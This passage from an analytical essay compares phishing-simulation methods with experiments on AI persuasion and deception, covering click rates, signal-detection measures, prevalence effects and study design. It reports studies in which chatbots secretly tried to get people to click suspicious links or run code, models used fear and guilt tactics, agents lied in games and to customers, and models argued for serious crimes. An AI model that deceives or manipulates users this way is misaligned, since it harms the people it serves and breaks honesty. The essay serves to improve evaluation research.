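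The two correlations are almost the same size, but the 2020 result concerns how well different emails work, which matters for comparing writers, while the 2024 result concerns which people are at risk. Neither study tested AI-written emails.

Stated intentions may be even worse predictors of behaviour. In *Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice*, Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues (2014) asked employees how they would act in described situations and also sent them phishing emails. According to a summary by the security company CybSafe, the survey answers did not correlate with behaviour in the experiments. The summary also reports that employees were more likely to fall for the emails they received when these included details about them. Francia and colleagues may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, even if their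 percentages do not apply to real inboxes.

AI persuasion tests can have the same weakness if they ask participants how convincing a model's argument was instead of measuring whether it changed what they believed or did. Developers may still use ratings because they are cheap to collect, but they should first check how well ratings predict the outcome they care about. Hakim and colleagues' 84 emails were too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from almost none. About 400 messages would reduce the correlation's margin of error to ±0.1, if enough people saw each message to measure its effect precisely.

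### Why volunteers click more

The click rate for AI-written emails was 54% among Heiding and colleagues' volunteers and 10.0% in Braunschweig. Chance cannot explain this difference, because the volunteers' confidence interval starts at 35%. AI cannot fully explain it either, because the volunteers also clicked more on emails written by people. The click rate for human-written spear phishing was 54% among the volunteers, whose email came from a human expert, and 24% in Braunschweig. For ordinary phishing, it was 12% among the volunteers and 4% in Braunschweig.

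The volunteers' rates were therefore two to three times as high for human-written emails and more than five times as high for AI-written ones. The people, the setting or the lures probably raised all the rates, and a stronger model or better information may have further raised the rate for AI-written emails. This separation of causes is rough because only three volunteers clicked on the ordinary phishing email.

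Phishing emails written without AI can also get high click rates from university students. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 55% of 1,350 students clicked, with rates of 42%, 45% and 78% for the three lures. A 54% click rate among people recruited around campuses is therefore not remarkable in itself.

Volunteering does not always produce high rates, as the 4.5% for older volunteers shows. What people volunteered for may matter more. Heiding and Lermen suggest that people who know they are in a study of emails become more cautious. Braunschweig's staff were expecting a phishing exercise, whereas the university volunteers were expecting marketing tailored to their interests. The volunteers then received an email about research in their field, so clicking was reasonable, and some explained that they were looking for such an opportunity.

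Experience with simulations may lower workplace click rates too. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 campaigns at six institutions between 2011 and 2018. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% after its tenth. But rates also fell from 23.5% in 2011 to 9.9% in 2017, so the drop with experience may partly reflect growing public awareness or different lures.

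The existing data show that neither chance nor AI is a complete explanation. They cannot separate the remaining explanations, because the volunteer and workplace trials differ in all of these factors at once. The table lists comparisons that could separate them.

| Possible reason | Difference between the two trials | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Volunteers expected marketing, while staff expected a phishing exercise | Give random halves of the participants different descriptions of the study |
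| Information | Volunteers stated their university and field, while staff supplied nothing | Withhold these answers from the software for a random half |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to volunteers, while much smaller models wrote to staff | Have both models write from the same profiles |
| Attention to email | Volunteers signed up for emails, while some staff accounts may have been inactive | Record how many people open the emails in each setting |
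| Experience | The university trains its staff regularly, while the volunteers' training is unknown | Compare volunteers who have and have not had phishing simulations at work |

Ratios have the same problem as click rates. Among the volunteers, AI emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks per person as ordinary phishing, but in Braunschweig the ratio was about 1.8 among people with public profiles. An evaluator who treated the first ratio as a property of AI would greatly overestimate how much personalisation added in Braunschweig.

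One university could test the effects of expectation and information together by randomly dividing 400 volunteers into four groups, varying whether they expected marketing emails and whether the software saw their sign-up answers. With 100 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be at most 14 points, small enough to detect a factor that explained half of the 44-point gap. To measure the effect of volunteering, the university would also have to send the same emails to people who had not signed up.

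## Detection experiments: why the rarity of deception matters

Phishing simulations record how people respond to deceptive messages, but not to honest ones. In a detection experiment, such as the laboratory test by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, participants sort a mixture of both.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Calling a phishing email suspicious is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Calling an honest email suspicious is a false alarm. Signal detection theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to separate sensitivity from response bias, which a single score mixes together. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision*, describe sensitivity as a person's ability to tell the two kinds of email apart, and response bias as a general tendency to give one answer.

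The theory assumes that every email arouses some amount of suspicion, and that phishing emails arouse more on average. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of email. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The person calls an email suspicious if it passes a certain threshold. With H as the hit rate and F as the false alarm rate:

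d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(H) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share H of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0. The second quantity, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the person leans towards treating emails as honest and negative when they lean towards suspicion.

A person who flags 80% of deceptive messages and 10% of honest ones has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Someone who guessed would flag the same share of both kinds, so their d′ would be 0.

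### Better judgement or general distrust

Suppose two training courses each start with staff like this person. The figures are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After course A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| After course B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

If staff click on every phishing email they fail to flag, a phishing simulation would show the click rate falling from 20% to 10% after either course. But course A made staff better at distinguishing phishing from honest emails, while course B only made them more suspicious of all emails, so they now distrust twice as many honest ones as before. Detecting this difference requires a test that includes honest emails.

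*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) applied the theory in two online experiments. Participants judged whether emails were phishing, decided what to do with them, or did both. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable. Those who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. Participants performed differently when judging emails than when deciding what to do with them, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

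Distrust can still be useful. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that reducing response bias has a greater net benefit than increasing sensitivity. A company might therefore reasonably prefer course B if it were much cheaper, but the company would need the false alarm rate to know how many real invoices and requests its staff would ignore.

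Scores on these tasks may be a poor measure of security in daily life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a similar task to people whose home computers were already being monitored in a long-term study. The scores were unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses on those computers. This is weak evidence against the task, because malicious software can reach a computer in many ways besides phishing.

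### Choosing the honest messages

The false alarm rate depends on which honest messages the tester picks, just as the click rate depends on the lure. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a set of artificial company emails and counts the phishing-like cues in each. More cues made phishing emails easier to classify correctly, but some legitimate emails had the same cues, which made them ambiguous. Each extra cue multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a factor 2.14 times as large for phishing emails as for legitimate ones.

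A tester who mixes phishing with bland newsletters will therefore record few false alarms and overestimate people's judgement. Genuine password resets, payment requests and urgent deadlines make a harder and fairer comparison. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and choose legitimate emails that look too suspicious. In the Instagram survey, participants found the old Enron emails odder than the AI phishing.

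### How many flags are right

Prevalence is the share of all messages a person receives that are deceptive. The share of a person's flags that are right depends on prevalence as well as on skill. With p as the prevalence, that share is:

H × p / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to the person who flags 80% of deceptive messages and 10% of honest ones, for every 1,000 messages received.

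| Prevalence | Deceptive messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |

The person's skill is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, a security team would have to read 107 reports to find eight attacks, because honest messages are so much more common.

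### Do people lower their guard?

The table also assumes that the person keeps catching 80% of deceptive messages however rare they become, which may not be true. Psychologists have found that when targets are rare, such as weapons in baggage scans, people miss a larger share of them. This is called the prevalence effect. Truth-default theory predicts something similar for lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) explains that, under this theory, people generally assume honesty because deception is rare and mostly the work of a few prolific liars.

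In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyse several experiments, including one in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The researchers randomly assigned the students to see mostly blocks with 10% cancerous cells or mostly blocks with 90%, and told them the proportion each time. At 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As prevalence rose, they missed a smaller share of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms more often, as one would expect if they lowered their threshold for calling a cell cancerous.

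When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose, because the typical student already missed more targets than they caught. Taking the majority verdict of several participants on each AI reply could also raise the miss rate if manipulative replies are rare.

The evidence for email is thinner. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), participants each handled 300 emails in simulated clerical work, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so each fivefold drop in prevalence, for example, would lower accuracy by a similar amount. But the study had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each person in the 1% group saw three attacks, so if the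 groups were equal in size, that group saw 33 attacks in total.

*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found an effect of prevalence. According to a summary in the student journal article *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, 54 people each sorted 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. Low prevalence reduced sensitivity, so it did more than shift people's threshold for calling an email phishing. They may have read less carefully when there was little phishing to find, in which case telling them to be more suspicious would not fully restore their performance. However, detection was close to chance throughout the paper's experiments, which makes changes in sensitivity hard to measure.

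*An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, a later master's thesis (Wei, 2023), tried to replicate the effect using a larger set of real emails, with prevalences of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Sensitivity, threshold and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. There could still be an effect, because at 1% each participant sees so few phishing emails that their miss rate is very imprecise. The prevalence effect probably applies to phishing as it does to images, but these experiments don't show how large it is in a real inbox.

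### Guards that stay up

A person's threshold also depends on recent experience. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained participants on sets of emails that were 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, and tested them before and after on sets that were 20% phishing. Those who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it afterwards, but also raised more false alarms. Their later study, *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (2023), reports that frequent phishing in training affects sensitivity as well as response bias.

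Epping and colleagues found a similar result outside the laboratory, on a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform also included images with known answers to give people feedback, and the researchers had cancerous cells make up either 20% or 50% of these. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them.

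### When a lower guard makes sense

Missing more deceptive messages when they are rare need not be carelessness. On a scale where honest emails arouse an average suspicion of 0, the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is:

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

Suppose that 1% of messages are deceptive and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The best threshold for the person with a d′ of 2.12 is then so high that they catch only about 14% of deceptive messages. They make about nine mistakes in 1,000 messages, compared with 101 at their original threshold.

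If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero, and the person should act as though half of all messages were deceptive. They would then catch 86% of deceptive messages and wrongly flag 14% of honest ones. An employee who could let in an attacker may be closer to this second case, while a participant in an experiment, who loses nothing by missing a fake email, may be closer to the first. Laboratory tests could therefore exaggerate how much less vigilant people become at work.

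### Tests in which half the statements are lies

Suppose an AI developer asks participants to judge 100 statements by a model, half of them lies, and the participants flag 80% of the lies and 10% of the true statements. The developer could report that 89% of the flagged statements were lies. If only 1% of the model's statements are lies in ordinary use, that figure would fall to about 7%, so most reports made through a button for reporting lies would be about true statements. And if people relax because lies are rare, they would catch fewer than 80% of them, and the test would underestimate how often the model's lies succeed.

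No single prevalence figure is realistic for AI deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the rate at which AI customer service agents deceived customers varied substantially between models and between eight kinds of service. The rate also depends on what counts as deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what AI agents in a game said they would do next with what they did. Without permission to lie, 44% of the agents' declarations were dishonest, and with permission, 65% were. In most of these cases, the agent was bluffing or attacked a different target than the one it had declared. Agents promised peace and then attacked in about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

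Evaluators should therefore publish the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that readers can work out the share of correct flags for any prevalence. They also have to vary the prevalence to find out whether the hit rate itself changes with it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a related experiment that varied how many AI errors participants saw, on easy or hard tasks, to test whether people use the AI less when it makes more errors. A version for deception would replace the errors with lies and include the same lies at every prevalence, so that a difference in hit rate could not be due to one group seeing lies that were harder to detect.

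The main obstacle to testing people at realistic rates of deception is time. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, Nasser and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that using equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails was unrealistic, but note that realistic rates would require participants to judge far more emails. At the pace of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' test, 40 emails in ten minutes, a person would need more than eight hours to see 20 phishing emails at a prevalence of 1%. It is more practical to recruit many people who each see one or two lies, which gives a poor measure of each person's ability but a good average for the group.

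### Tests in which everyone meets a persuader

Everyone who chats with the model in Google DeepMind's investment task faces a persuasion attempt. But participants have little chance to learn from a single conversation how common persuasion is in the study, so its high prevalence should not by itself make them more wary.

The lack of honest advice is a larger problem, because without it researchers cannot tell whether a participant who resists the model has judged its arguments well or distrusts all AI advice. Suppose a developer adds a warning label, and the share of participants who follow bad advice falls from 40% to 30%. If the share who follow sound advice also falls, from 70% to 60%, participants have not become better at telling the two apart. If each refusal counts as a flag, d′ is 0.78 both with and without the label.

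Evaluators can detect this by randomly assigning some participants to a model that gives accurate, balanced advice in their interest, on the same topic and in the same style. A comparison group that reads neutral text would not work, because those participants have no advice to accept or reject.

### False alarms by AI judges

Developers can also use AI models to check messages, but these models miss some deceptive messages and flag some honest ones. Heiding and colleagues tested five language models as phishing detectors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger of two sets, with no false alarms. Models caught more phishing emails when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention, and false alarms did not increase.

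Even a test that produces no false alarms needs to include many honest emails. Zero false alarms in 100 honest emails would be compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 3%. If one email in 1,000 were phishing, a 3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every real attack.

Some AI judges have the opposite bias. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), language models tended to judge messages true whether or not they were, even when told the actual proportion of lies.

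These errors can also distort measurements of propensity, because a human or automated judge has to decide which of a model's replies are manipulative. Suppose 5% of replies are manipulative, and the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. The measured propensity would be 13.5%, and a model that never manipulated anyone would still score 10%. If safety training halved the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 11.75%, and the training would appear to have had little effect.

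If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can recover the true propensity by subtracting F from the measured rate and dividing by H − F. In the first case, that is (13.5% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or 5%. To learn those rates, they need replies that careful human reviewers have sorted, including many harmless ones that resemble manipulation, such as an honest warning about a real deadline.

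## Experiments in which people talk with a persuasive AI

In 2024 Google DeepMind ran a test much like a phishing simulation, except that the requests came from a chatbot. Participants from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, believed they were trying out a general chatbot that would help them learn new things. The chatbot had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link, find a particular researcher's email address or run unreadable code in their browser. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of participants who did each.

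| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

Every model persuaded some people, which the researchers attributed to the trusted setting of a paid study. The test had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many participants would have clicked if the chatbot had shown them the link without trying to persuade them. The models' ranking also depends on the request. Gemini 1.0 Pro got the most clicks but did worst on the other two requests, so a developer who tested only the link would have misidentified the most persuasive model overall.

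Two other tests in the series did have a comparison, and the models did poorly in both. In one, participants could give part of a £20 bonus to charity. The average gift was between £2.61 and £4.10 in every group, and talking to a model made no significant difference. In the other, a persuader argued for the right or wrong answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. Human persuaders shifted beliefs towards the wrong answer by 23% on average, and no model shifted them by more than 9%.

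### Three topics in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues gave every test a comparison group. They ran the investment task, a public policy task and a health task in Britain, the United States and India, making nine studies with 10,101 participants in total. About a third of the participants read information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive in the other half.

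In the policy task, participants gave their view on a national policy, such as whether American police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the campaign groups and supplements.

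As before, changing sides meant crossing the midpoint of the scale. The other participants counted as strengthening their view only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, so a move to 75 counted as no change.

The percentages below come from the published counts. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the cards.

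| Topic | Outcome | Cards | AI not told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy | Strengthened view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
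| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health | Strengthened view | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI was clearly more effective than the cards at influencing beliefs about policy and finance. In health, it was more effective on one measure, and only when told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

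### How much depends on the cards

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends largely on how the cards performed in each domain. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened the views of 49% of participants in finance and 59% in health, while the cards strengthened 17% and 58%. The odds ratio for the model relative to the cards was therefore 4.76 in finance (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21) and 1.04 in health (0.82 to 1.32).

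The researchers point out that the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A group that read neutral text would have shown how many people change their answer just because someone asks them twice.

The model also seems to have performed badly in health. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it had no instruction to manipulate, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on medical subjects made it stick closely to its instructions. If so, the low efficacy in health reflects those safeguards more than people's resistance to health advice, and a version without the safeguards might be much more effective.

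### What the bonus choices measure

In the investment task, the staked dollar could double, stay the same or fall by half. The possible gain was twice the possible loss, so staking was a good bet unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. Participants staked the money on the strategy they had chosen, which was not necessarily the one the model recommended. The increase from 52% to about 60% may therefore mean that a conversation made people more confident in their own plans, so it is weak evidence that the model led anyone to act against their own interests.

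The AI had no significant effect on donations, which require a real sacrifice. But the manipulative model had an estimated odds ratio of 1.25, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.58. Because so few people in any group donated, the result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to sign petitions, ask for a health adviser and spend bonus money in the policy and health tasks, although fewer of them strengthened their views. British and American participants were more alike. According to the paper's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between them were not significant, but its table lists only 12 comparisons, of which 7 were not significant.

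These comparisons pool the people who talked with the AI and the people who read cards. They show that Indian participants signed more petitions overall, which could have happened without the AI. To test whether the AI is more persuasive in India, researchers would have to calculate the difference in signing between the AI and card groups in each country, then compare those differences. The policies also differed, since Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and Americans discussed public broadcasting. Akbulut and colleagues are right that a developer should not assume a British result holds in India, but their tests do not show where the model has the most influence.

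### Why more manipulation did not bring more persuasion

An AI judge was used to check the model's replies in the policy task for the eight manipulative tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. Yet the two versions were almost equally persuasive. 49% and 46% of opponents changed sides, respectively, and equal shares donated.

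The obvious explanation is that the tactics added little. Both versions argued for the same side, and ordinary arguments may have produced most of the effect. Some tactics may have made the AI less persuasive. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those who encountered attacks on other groups, or attempts to make them distrust the people and institutions around them, were more likely to. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

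These associations are hard to interpret because the model chose its tactics during the conversation. It may have appealed to fear more often when a participant resisted, in which case the resistance caused the tactic. To measure how a tactic affects participants, researchers would have to assign the model's tactics at random.

The judge's mistakes would also hide a real link. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed a few of the difficult cases agreed with it only slightly more than expected by chance. The 8.8% is probably not all false alarms, however, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of the model's replies when the model talked to simulated participants and just had to help them decide.

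People's experiences in the two groups also differed less than the two percentages suggest. If tactics were spread evenly over replies, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one manipulative tactic 84% of the time with the instruction and 37% of the time without it.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the instruction to manipulate did raise the share of participants who strengthened their views, from 42% to 49% in finance and from 50% to 59% in health. It also raised the share who changed sides in health from 41% to 55%. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy task, so the safest reading is that propensity did not predict efficacy on that one topic. A developer still has to measure each separately, because a model that manipulates less may be just as influential.

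### AI against paid human persuaders

Cards cannot answer objections, so they are a weak comparison for a persuasive AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. The 888 participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a human or AI persuader, who was told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

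Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans) than for the right one (88.6% and 85.1%). Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer without persuasion, so measuring the persuader's effect requires a comparison with the group that had no persuader.

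| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Because each question had two answers, these figures should match the rates at which people followed the persuader. They differ by up to seven points, so small differences in this study deserve caution. But deception by Claude clearly lowered participants' accuracy more than deception by a person did, by about 15 points compared with about 8.

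The quiz mixed honest and dishonest advice, so its results can show whether people told them apart. If choosing the other answer counts as rejecting the advice, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 with either kind of persuader. People working alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well. Claude had more influence because participants accepted more of its advice, both honest and dishonest.

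Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The quiz takers seem to have noticed that it was unreliable. A test with a single question would have exaggerated how persuasive Claude would be to someone who used it repeatedly.

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, people followed the AI about as often as they had followed humans overall, and more often when it was deceiving them. That study recruited no new human persuaders, so its comparison with the human persuaders in the first study is not randomised.

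The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants, who typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants' agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

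| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

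Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the effect of each of 275 human persuaders, whereas the Braunschweig study had only one expert. The most persuasive person had an effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among participants who began opposed, 48% changed sides after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to.

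### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The debaters' replies were 54 words long and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

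This result limits what chat experiments can predict about phishing. Someone writing an email can spend an hour on it, and the recipient will not read several 300-word messages. The AI's speed makes phishing cheaper but does not make a single email more persuasive. This may be one reason GPT-4 only matched a professional writer when employees received emails from both. The chat platform also slowed people down, because they could not paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

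*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) earlier measured what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. The study randomly assigned 76,977 British adults to conditions using 19 models and 707 political issues. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, and the table shows what increased this effect.

| Change | Added effect |
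|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 3.5 points |
| Extra training for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The small effect of personal information is the most useful result for phishing research. In Braunschweig, personalised emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, but the two kinds of email also used different stories. Here the model argued about the same issues with and without personal information about the participant, and the effect of that information never exceeded one point. Personal details may still matter more in phishing, where they help a stranger seem familiar, than in a political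 discussion, where the participant has already agreed to listen.

Models were most persuasive when told to rely on facts. The most persuasive conversations contained the most claims of fact, but many of those claims were false. With these instructions, only 62% of the claims made by the later version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make information up became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

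Participants rarely noticed inaccurate claims. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Counting user complaints would therefore be a poor way to measure how often a model deceives users.

### Beliefs and actions

How much an AI changes people's attitudes may not predict how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to try to change both in 14,779 people. The AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Developers who want to know whether a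 model can get people to act therefore have to measure behaviour directly.

In the final test of the contest with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had worked for. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

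In 2024, by contrast, talking to a model made no significant difference to donations. Models have improved since then, but the tests also differed in bonus size and instructions, so comparing their results cannot show by how much. The fundraisers were also in an unfamiliar setting, typing to people who would never see them. Finally, people give away a pound they received minutes earlier more easily than money from their own account.

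The researchers asked the same people again in September 2026. Most of the effect on opinions had gone, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

### Tests without human targets

No ethics committee would let a model try to recruit participants to terrorism, so the research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models attempt this kind of persuasion, without exposing anyone to the result. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for serious crimes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 35%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro in almost all.

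These rates depend on the test's settings, much as a click rate depends on the lure. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions. It fell from about 90% to 25% when the model did more reasoning before each answer. The rate also rose and fell between successive Gemini releases, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

FAR.AI's test measures a model's willingness to help with a harmful request, which is a different propensity from using guilt or fear in an argument about farm subsidies. A model could refuse every extreme request and still manipulate people about their savings. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism separately from the experiments with participants.

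Kowal and colleagues also criticise Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found no evidence that the model was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. The odds of participants changing sides were more than twice as high with the new model, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. Kowal and colleagues think the new model probably is more effective. They are right that the test is too imprecise to be reassuring, but it also leaves open whether the true increase is large, small or zero.

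Other tests replace the human target with a simulated one. Akbulut and colleagues had a second model play participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those found with real people, though the instruction raised the rate with real people too. The researchers suspect that simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They also note that they could instruct the model more aggressively when no person would see its replies.

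*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds its test environments from records of people persuading one another. Even small models became much more persuasive in these environments after training. This approach makes it practical to try thousands of variations, but a model may learn what works in the test environment rather than what works on people. Developers could use such tests to choose which versions to try on human participants, if they check that the two kinds of test rank models in the same order.

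### Five questions from phishing research

Phishing researchers have learned to ask what participants knew, whether they acted, how many lures the test used, what it compared those lures with, and who took part. The table applies the first four questions to the main experiments with human participants.

| Experiment | What participants knew or believed | Act observed | Topics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
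| Link-clicking test, 2024 | A chatbot would help them learn | Clicking, searching, running code | Three requests | None |
| Policy, finance and health, 2026 | In finance and health, they were trying a new service | Petitions, requests for advice, bonus money | Three policies and one pair of funds per country, three health problems | Cards arguing for one side |
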